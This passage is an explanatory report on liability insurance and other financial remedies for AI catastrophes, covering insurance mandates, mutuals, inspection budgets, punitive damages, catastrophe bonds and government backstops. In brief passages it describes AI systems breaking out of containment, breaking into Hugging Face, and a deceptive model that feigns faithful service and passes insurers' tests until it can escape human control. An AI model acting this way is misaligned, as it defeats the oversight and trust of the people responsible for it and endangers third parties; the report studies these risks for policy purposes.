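A captive insurer with a single owner would not satisfy the requirement. The insurer would also need a strong credit rating, such as an A from AM Best, which grades insurers on their ability to pay claims. An insurer that undercharged a developer to please it would risk losing that rating. A captive has less reason to protect its rating because it has no other customers to win.

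Under this law, an insurer would have much more reason to inspect, because one claim could cost it $2 billion and it would have perhaps five clients to study. Trout would also consider requiring insurers to search systematically for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Finding insurers to sell the cover would be much harder. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, at premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. The market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million.

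A developer that could not get cover would have to stop. Weil is fairly relaxed about this, and writes that a company slowing down because it can't afford the premium is evidence of "the system working". Trout thinks that halting AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. Weil is describing cover that is too expensive and Trout is describing cover that isn't available, but lawmakers may find it hard to tell the two apart. An insurer might refuse a developer because the developer is reckless, or because the insurer doesn't understand its models.

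The narrow mandate would also give insurers very few claims to learn from. An event like the Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report that AIUC wrote with other insurers, expects insurers to gain experience from covering businesses that use AI agents instead. It says these businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and standards, and that insurers could then apply similar methods to the developers' catastrophic risks. However, insurers may not learn much about catastrophes from routine failures.

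### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout proposes two ways to supply the missing insurance. Developers could set up a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government could force insurance companies to form a pool to sell it. American regulators call such a pool a joint underwriting association and typically allow one where the ordinary market has failed. Trout would encourage developers to form the mutual and threaten them with the pool. The threat might work because the pool would charge more, whereas a mutual returns surplus premiums to its members.

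If five equal members shared a $2 billion claim, each would pay $400 million. The developer at fault would bear a fifth of the loss and its rivals would bear the rest, so each member would have a reason to check on the others. But a new mutual would start with little money. Even if it collected $600 million to $1 billion a year in premiums, it would need two to three and a half years to cover one full claim. It would therefore need capital from its members, reinsurance, or the right to demand extra payments after an accident, as the nuclear operators' mutual has.

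*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also describes captives and mutual pools as the next plausible private arrangement, but for groups of businesses that use AI in similar ways. Members would pay for routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for larger ones. This is less ambitious than insuring frontier developers against catastrophes.

The evidence that mutuals prevent losses comes largely from case studies. Trout writes that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers regulating successfully involve mutuals, and cites research on insurers of lawyers, police departments and nuclear plants. Members know their own industry, can pressure each other, and keep the savings when claims fall. Even Abraham and Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers usually reduce harm, make an exception for mutuals and other specialists. But scholars tend to study success stories, and firms that agree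 to insure one another may already have been unusually careful.

Monopoly insurers also seem to invest more in preventing losses, and Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence. A monopoly can make its clients safer without then losing them to cheaper competitors. However, Kirchgässner studied a public monopoly, and a private one might prefer to raise its prices and keep the profit. Trout would address this by regulating premiums or using a mutual. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly might also oppose a stricter industry standard, since it would pay the claims against every developer that fell short.

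AI developers would make awkward partners in a mutual. Trout hopes they would lend it engineers, as utilities lend staff to inspect each other's plants. A utility's engineer has little use for another plant's secrets, but an OpenAI engineer who examined an unreleased Google model could learn valuable ones. The established developers could also use the mutual to raise a newcomer's premium or refuse to insure it. Lawmakers would probably have to give decisions about individual members to people who don't work for any member.

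A compulsory pool would avoid that conflict, and its members could easily afford the claims. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus, so five $2 billion claims in a single year would use less than 1 per cent of it. Trout compares the pool to American Nuclear Insurers, which is a weak precedent for compulsion because insurers formed that pool before Congress required any cover. Trout expects a compulsory pool to prevent fewer accidents than a mutual would, but more than ordinary insurers would.

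Either insurer would gain if legislators weakened the liability that it covers. Trout offers some reassurance, noting that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within the profession, that courts often award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These points are less reassuring for a mutual, because its owners would include some of the richest companies in the world and would want weaker liability too.

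### When the developer changes its models

Developers replace their models within months, so an insurer's assessment could soon be out of date. Weil would therefore insure the developer as a whole, rather than a particular model, for a year at a time, with the insurer adjusting the premium as the developer's work changed. Insurers already adjust premiums for workplace injury cover, where an employer pays a premium based on its expected wage bill and settles the difference at the end of the year.

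A major change would require the insurer to underwrite the developer again before the year was up. Weil gives three examples: a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model that had previously run only on the company's servers, and abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The insurer would handle ordinary updates through its regular monitoring.

An insurer would easily notice a public release, but it would usually depend on the developer to report a training run. New abilities are the hardest to detect, because someone has to test for them before anyone knows the policy needs changing. The rule would also have to cover models the developer uses only internally, since one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype.

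Yearly policies don't suit downloadable models well. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the insurer can demand better safeguards before it renews the policy. Once people have downloaded a model, the insurer can still raise the premium or refuse to renew, but nobody can recall the copies. The insurer would therefore have to consider years of possible misuse before agreeing to cover the release.

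Weil would base the premium on what an insurer can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how widely the developer deploys its models. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. These rules are meant to keep insurers honest about disasters too large for them to pay for. They could backfire, as lawsuits over data breaches did, because an insurer that fears being sued over an assessment has a reason to keep it vague.

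The law would also have to specify how large losses must be before the policy starts paying. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that begins only when the developer has exhausted its own assets. For a developer with $1 billion, a $2 billion policy would then pay for losses between $1 billion and $3 billion. The developer would remain fully exposed to smaller accidents, and victims of a large one could collect three times as much. But Anthropic's insurer would pay nothing until losses passed $131 billion, so it would have little reason to prevent smaller losses. If the main purpose is inspection, the largest developers need cover that starts after a modest deductible, even though this creates more moral hazard.

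### Bills in Congress

The most prominent proposal in Congress for private oversight relies on auditors rather than insurers. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil wrote in July 2026 that Congress would have to amend the bill to connect the audits to insurance.

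In October, members of Congress proposed new rules on AI liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Laws like these would expose insurers to more claims, but liability alone doesn't make a developer buy insurance.

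A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, comes closer to the legal side of Trout's design. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt the businesses that use their models. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does $1 billion of property damage. A narrow insurance mandate could borrow this definition. Developers of downloadable models would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The institute's summary of the bill lists no insurance requirement, so victims of a very large disaster would have a strong claim against a company that might be unable to pay.

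### What the premiums would buy

At an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, or $600 million to $1 billion for five developers. Insurers gave those rates for much lower limits, so the real price could be higher, and insurers might not sell this much cover at all.

For Anthropic, $200 million is about 0.15 per cent of the money it had on hand. Smaller developers would struggle to pay. The start-up Cohere, for example, had annualised revenue of about $100 million in mid-2025, less than the lowest of these premiums. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. That would help small companies, but a small company could still train a dangerous model.

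Nobody knows what share of premiums an AI insurer would spend on inspection. American Nuclear Insurers spends about a quarter of its premiums on engineers, administration, taxes and brokers or keeps it as profit, so a quarter is a generous upper limit for inspection alone. The table also shows 10 per cent and 2 per cent, which are guesses.

The figure of $1 million per specialist in the table is also an assumption. The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, had a budget of about $250,000 per employee around 2010. The table's figure is higher because AI experts are much more expensive and need computing power for their tests.

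| Share of premiums spent on inspection | Money for inspecting five developers | Specialists in total | Specialists per developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $12–20 million | 12–20 | 2–4 |
| 10% | $60–100 million | 60–100 | 12–20 |
| 25% | $150–250 million | 150–250 | 30–50 |

The middle row is in the same range as the $84 million a year that IFP thinks America's public testing center needs. If specialists cost $2 million each, the last two columns halve. If insurers would sell only $500 million of cover to each developer, all the figures fall by three-quarters, and spending 10 per cent on inspection would pay for three to five specialists per developer.

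An insurer might also spend less on monitoring than it could afford. Suppose the real chance of a $2 billion loss is 1 per cent a year, so average claims are $20 million per developer. Inspectors who halved that chance would save the insurer $10 million, but the team in the middle row would cost $12 million to $20 million. If the chance were 5 per cent, the same team would save $50 million, well above its cost.

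The quoted premiums don't show which of these is closer to the truth. At 6 per cent, an insurer breaks even before expenses if a developer causes a full $2 billion loss once every 17 years, and at 10 per cent once every ten years. Insurers may think disasters are that likely, or they may be charging extra because they don't know how likely disasters are. In the second case, much of the premium would end up as profit, or as refunds to the members of a mutual. Lawmakers who wanted a certain amount of inspection would be safer requiring it directly than relying on the size of the premium.

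### What inspectors would need to see

Trout and colleagues describe several tests that insurers could use or require. Standard benchmarks allow comparisons between models, and evaluations in realistic conditions show how often a system fails. In red teaming, experts attack a system to find out how badly it can go wrong. In chaos testing, they introduce faults into a group of AI agents to see whether failures spread. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat such tests regularly because models and attack methods change from month to month.

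They wrote mainly about businesses that use AI agents. To assess a frontier developer, inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, including versions without the usual safeguards. Inspectors who tested only a public model that refuses to help with hacking would learn little about a version trained to refuse less, like those that broke into Hugging Face. They would also need the developer's test results, its records of near misses, and enough access to its logs to check that those records were complete.

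An insurer can gather some useful information without access to a model. Trout and colleagues suggest asking who is responsible for AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. An insurer could learn a lot, for example, from finding out that a safety chief has no authority to delay a release.

Trout and colleagues propose meaningfully lower premiums for developers that give deeper access. They report that nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40 per cent depending on engineers' safety reports. A 40 per cent difference is little money for a nuclear plant, whose liability premium is small, but it would be $48 million to $80 million a year for an AI developer with $2 billion of cover. That would probably be enough to pay for better logs, but not to make a developer give up a lead over its rivals. Refusing to renew the policy would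 be a much stronger threat, because a developer could not legally operate without cover.

Some of developers' reasons for limiting inspectors' access are good. Inspectors could leak trade secrets, and a thief who stole an inspector's credentials might be able to copy a model. Having inspectors work on the developer's machines would reduce that risk but give the developer control of their tools. Governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, as Trout and colleagues propose. Insurers would then depend on government testers for some of the most important facts about the risks they cover.

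## What can be done about AI catastrophes too large to insure?

Even the $2 billion policies that Trout would make developers buy would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses from the AI disasters people fear most. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. To address losses that insurers can't pay, writers on AI liability have proposed punitive damages for near misses, liability shared among developers, catastrophe bonds and government cover, but none of these deals well with the very worst cases.

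### What makes a risk insurable

CSIS judged AI by Berliner's nine criteria of insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses to six. The loss should happen by chance, and the insurer should be able to estimate how likely and how large it is. Losses at different clients should be independent, so that one event doesn't hit them all. The largest possible loss should have a limit. The premium should be acceptable to both insurer and client. Clients shouldn't cause losses on purpose or become much more careless once insured.

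The table applies these criteria to three disasters that a developer might cause: a cyberattack that costs its victims $5 billion, a pandemic that begins with a virus someone designed using a model and costs as much as COVID-19 did, and human extinction.

| Criterion | $5 billion cyberattack | $16 trillion pandemic | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happens by chance | Yes, from the developer's side | Yes, from the developer's side | Yes, from the developer's side |
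| Insurer can estimate it | Roughly | Size roughly, chance hardly at all | No |
| Independent losses | Only if clients use different models | No | No |
| Limited maximum loss | Yes | Far beyond any insurer's means | No |
| Workable premium | Probably | No | No |
| Little moral hazard | If the insurer monitors | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The cyberattack is about the size of NotPetya, which cost insurers $3 billion in 2017 without making cyber insurance unprofitable. But insurers spread that loss over many policies. If a single developer sought $5 billion of liability cover, that would be ten times the $500 million above which Trout expects the market to fail. Many victims of a large computer failure also have no insurance. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the American economy tens of billions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues, while estimates of insured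 losses range from $400 million to $1.5 billion.

If the pandemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, claims would average $16 billion a year, before the insurer added a charge for holding capital. Insurance against extinction fails in a more basic way, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

### How much could insurers pay?

Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without overwhelming them. They expect almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 give this view some support. They cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many insurers then stopped covering terrorism.

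Insurers have far more capital than that. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion. If insurers and reinsurers in the rest of the world held three times as much, the total would be $4.4 trillion, little more than a quarter of the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone. Insurers also could not spend it all on one disaster, because the same money has to cover claims on houses, cars and factories.

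### The judgment-proof insurer

A developer that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, and an insurer is in the same position once the loss exceeds its capital. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer has $20 billion in capital. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only its $20 billion, so its average loss is $20 million a year. A premium based on that figure reflects 0.2 per cent of the average harm.

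A precaution that halved the risk would save the public an average of $5 billion a year but save the insurer only $10 million. If the precaution cost $100 million, the insurer would have no reason to insist on it. With a policy limit of $2 billion, the insurer would save just $1 million.

The insurer has even less incentive to make a catastrophe smaller. If an emergency plan reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $100 billion, the public would save an average of $9.9 billion a year, but the insurer would save nothing because either loss would bankrupt it.

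### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and disables a hospital's computers before engineers stop it. Ordinary damages would cover the harm to the hospital and its patients. Weil would add punitive damages for the much greater harm the developer had risked. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

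If a developer's conduct carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $10 billion. A court can't collect damages after the catastrophe, so it has to collect them after a smaller accident caused by the same conduct. If that conduct had a 1-in-10 chance of causing such an accident, the court divides $10 billion by 0.1 and awards $100 billion. The developer's expected payment is then $10 billion, equal to the expected harm.

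In *28*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil told Filan (2024) that punitive damages would cover only risks above what a developer could insure. Weil put the largest existing policies at about $10 billion and would start with a low threshold, then raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of losses above $100 billion.

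The sums grow quickly. Weil gave the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the first risk comes to $1 billion. The second comes to $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If the accident that revealed these risks had a 1-in-10 chance of happening, the award would be the $81 billion total divided by that chance, or $810 billion.

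#### Would courts allow it?

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil wants them to be available without either, a change that state courts or legislatures could make. The constitutional limit on the size of awards is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the right to due process. If the hospital's losses were $100 million, a ratio of nine to one would allow $900 million in punitive damages, less than 1 per cent of the $100 billion that Weil's formula requires.

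Courts may consider harm that could have happened but didn't. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil's proposal would therefore probably require the Supreme Court to change its approach, because neither a state court nor Congress can override a constitutional limit.

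Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could estimate the risk well. Weil expects juries to hear competing experts and thinks rough estimates would be good enough, as long as juries weren't biased in one direction. But a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 would award $1 trillion, while one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion. Trout suspects that developers facing such unpredictable awards would see good lawyers as a safer investment than precautions. Weil replies, in a commentary published by LawAI, that every way of reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. This is true, but correcting a regulator's poor estimate is easier than reviving a company bankrupted by a jury's.

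#### Who could pay?

In the roughly 25 states that ban insurance for punitive damages, a developer would normally have to pay a $100 billion punitive award itself. In other states it could buy insurance, but the award would be five times the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover the award. A start-up worth $20 billion could not pay most of it, so that part would not deter the start-up.

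The formula should also account for victims who don't sue or don't win, by using the chance that an accident happens and leads to a successful suit. Hugging Face, for example, chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing. If only one victim in ten sued and won, the award would have to be $1 trillion to have the same effect.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe, a danger Weil acknowledges in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Suppose a developer cuts the chance of a small accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The formula raises the award to $1 trillion, so in theory the developer gains nothing. But if it has only $131 billion, preventing the small accidents cuts its average payment from $10 billion to $1.31 billion a year.

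Weil would reduce this danger by making awards largest where precautions against an accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That would encourage developers to take those precautions, but only if such accidents happen. Weil concedes that the framework wouldn't work very well if developers expect them to be rare.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the rest of the industry should owe the remainder. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay the customers of failed insurance companies. The proposal also resembles the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe after a nuclear accident, except that riskier developers would pay more.

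Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes a $300 billion loss. It pays everything it has, and four other developers owe the remaining $200 billion between them. One with a 10 per cent share of that owes $20 billion. If the chance of this disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, halving it would save that developer an average of $10 million a year and save all four $100 million. They could reasonably spend some of that on inspecting their rival or on safety tools they all share. They might also form a mutual insurer to cover these debts, as some large American law firms have done for their own liability.

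Friedman would normally make the responsible developer spend all its own money first, which limits moral hazard. The developer would then lose just as much as it does under ordinary liability, so any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals. Friedman also considers rescuing a developer that is close to an important safety breakthrough. This seems unwise, because nearly every developer could claim to be close to one, and a developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

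It would be hard to get competitors to inspect each other, for the same reasons that a mutual would be hard to run. The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive to be careful. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Spending heavily on containment would not reduce any of these, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Lawmakers could add safety test results to the formula, but someone would have to run and check the tests.

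The scheme would pay victims more than a single developer could, but five developers with $131 billion each would have only $655 billion, about 4 per cent of the cost of COVID-19. They would probably have less by the time they had to pay, since a catastrophe caused by one AI company would reduce the value of the others. Friedman accepts that the scheme would also do little if courts seldom held the first developer liable.

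### Selling the risk to investors

Pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have much more money than insurers, and some already take on natural disaster risk by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI catastrophes.

A developer would set up a separate company to sell the catastrophe bond. That company would put investors' money into safe assets and hold them as collateral. Each year the developer would pay investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bond ended, investors would get their money back. If one did, the company would use some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Because investors put up the money at the start, victims' compensation would not depend on whether investors could pay later.

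The contract has to define the trigger, the event that releases the money. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would allow quick payment, but the amount paid might not match the damage. The trigger could also be AI losses across the industry passing a set total, though a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of someone else's mistake. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it.

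AI Frontiers assumes that investors in the bonds would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. They would demand compensation for that loss plus four to six times as much again, so the bonds would have to pay 10 to 14 per cent interest a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would fund about $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

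That would be useful after the $5 billion cyberattack, but it would cover about 0.03 per cent of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic. At the same coupon, $1 trillion of cover would cost developers $100 billion to $140 billion a year. Investors may also want a higher coupon, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower the price of their AI shares, which hurricanes rarely do. Trout and colleagues note that even in the cyber market, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover.

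To encourage safety, AI Frontiers would tie the coupon to an independent index of each developer's precautions. Someone would have to build that index. Investors would need it because developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. Without it, a bond would create moral hazard, as an insurance policy with a flat premium does. With a good index, a bond could improve incentives, but only up to the amount of the collateral, because investors, like a bankrupt insurer, have nothing more to lose beyond that point.

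AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds could equally fail to sell because investors didn't understand the risk or didn't trust the trigger.

### The government as insurer

Governments can tax and borrow, so they can pay for disasters that no private company could. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a vital industry collapse. Developers may therefore already have a free, unwritten government guarantee, which gives them less reason to be careful. A formal scheme could reduce that moral hazard if the government charged developers for it in advance.

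#### Terrorism insurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is the best-known American backstop for losses too large to insure privately. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew cover that airlines' creditors and banks required, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress made insurers offer terrorism cover again and promised to share the largest losses. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was terrorism, and the programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

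Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all, and the government would pay the other $800 million. Preventing the attack would save the insurer only a third of the claims, so it has less reason to press its clients for better security. The government doesn't charge insurers in advance for this cover, and Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy that seems to have created moral hazard.

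A backstop could prevent a good deal of economic damage, which is a reason to set one up even if it makes no developer more careful. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up only $56 billion. Much of the rest came from consumers' fear, and the loss of insurance made the damage worse. They fear that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers suddenly withdrew.

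CSIS prefers the layered model used for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay first, the industry second and the government last. It wants Congress to wait for better data on losses before committing money, and to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe. A clear definition could help avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the dispute lasted years before they settled in 2024.

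A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, and officials would have to decide which losses belonged to the same event. A backstop can make companies less careful even if nobody ever uses it, so CSIS is too generous when it says that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers proved able to cope.

#### Charging for each training run

Under Trout's own plan, developers would have to pay the government a fee for each large training run, intended to reflect the run's risk. In return, the government would cover damage too large to insure. If a run carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the full fee would be $10 billion.

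The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 10 per cent of experts to choose "1 in 100" and 25 per cent do, those experts score well. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so answering honestly usually gives an expert the best chance of a high score, provided most of the others are honest too.

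Developers would also want a low fee, which would give them a reason to lie. Trout proposes ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, including far more independent experts than developers, and heavily fining anyone who colludes.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with several backers. Under quadratic financing, the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no addition. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This makes sense because each developer is tempted to let the others pay for research that helps several of them.

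The plan's advantage over the other remedies is that the developer pays before anything goes wrong. But it shares a weakness that Trout has pointed out in the nuclear system. The American government used to charge reactor owners a fee based on a plant's power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant carefully. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. A fee based only on these factors would encourage smaller training runs but not safer ones.

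Fees that did reflect safety would still reward only the precautions the surveyed experts knew about. Once a developer had paid its fee, the government would bear the loss, so the developer would have little financial reason to add a precaution the experts couldn't see. The limit on liability that Trout proposed earlier would have a similar effect on the developer's incentive to prevent losses above the limit.

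### Do ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes?

Weil argues that none of these remedies has to work perfectly, because the precautions that reduce insurable losses are largely the same ones that reduce the uninsurable risk. Better security stops thieves from stealing a model, whether they want to commit fraud or attack a power grid. Containment and monitoring stop a model from breaking into another company, and might also stop a more capable one from escaping human control. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began with weakened safeguards and a barrier that failed.

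This argument is persuasive for theft and containment, but an insurer may still pay for too little of the right precaution. Suppose a basic containment system costs $10 million a year and prevents $15 million of insurable losses, while a stronger one costs $60 million and prevents $20 million. The insurer will want the basic system, because the stronger one costs $50 million more and prevents only $5 million more in claims. If the stronger system also removed a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would be worth an extra $1 billion a year to the public.

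Other precautions against catastrophe do little to prevent everyday claims. A filter that stops a model from helping someone design a virus would prevent very few claims about copyright, bad advice or leaked data, which are more common. If the filter halved a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic, it would save the public an average of $8 billion a year, but it would save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $1 million a year.

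A deceptive model could also look like a good risk to an insurer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, another account of Weil's proposal, describes a system that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Such a system would pass an insurer's tests and cause no claims, so its developer might get a discount. Insurers could make the deception harder to find by pressing developers to train away every visible fault.

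Some disasters might not start with any one developer. Trout and colleagues warn that large numbers of AI agents could set off failures in one another, much as automated traders can in a market. Each insurer might find its own client's agents safe when tested alone. Preventing such failures would require testing how different companies' agents behave together, and an insurer that paid for those tests would share the benefit with its competitors.

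### What has to happen beforehand

No payment after the event can deter or compensate for human extinction, or any disaster that leaves courts unable to work. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. Near misses might give a warning, but a catastrophe could also come without one.

A fee charged in advance could in principle deter developers from risking extinction, but at the odds many experts give, no developer could pay it. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 per cent. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but even if a single training run carried a thousandth of that risk, the fee would be $4 trillion, at $10 million for each person alive. Charging it in full would amount to banning the run. Someone would have to decide before training begins whether the ban is sensible, as it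 would be if the experts are right, or a mistake because they are far too pessimistic.

Releasing a model for anyone to download is another decision that nobody can reverse. If the model could help people make a biological weapon, testers have to find that out beforehand, and someone needs the power to stop the release.

The public would have to pay in advance for disaster preparations such as faster vaccine production, because a bankrupt developer and its insurer would save nothing even if those preparations reduced the cost of a pandemic from $16 trillion to $1 trillion.

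## Could insurers replace paid auditors or a public agency?

Someone has to examine a dangerous model before its release, whether or not an insurer could pay for the damage. The main bills before American lawmakers would give that job to private auditors. Weil would give it to insurers, and thinks the state would then need little expertise of its own. Insurers would probably be stricter than auditors about losses they can pay for, but the state would still have a lot to do.

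### Regulators for hire

In a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would choose a level of safety and license private companies to achieve it, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which he compared to bank supervision. Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for CSIS's research, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Recent bills call the private companies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

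The argument for IVOs, as Weil summarises it, is that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep improving their tests.

### Bills and laws in December 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply its strictest rules to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more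 than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in October, when Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

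Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits. More importantly, Anthropic's evaluators would not need the licence on which Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends, even though Clark co-founded Anthropic. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits". Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

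Anthropic has promised to revise the part of its draft bill that would override state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as wanting states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

States have taken different approaches, according to Weil's July account. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort suits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in this year's session. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. A certificate from an IVO would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

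### What would make an auditor strict?

Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers of securities shopped around for good ratings, which pressured the agencies to give them.

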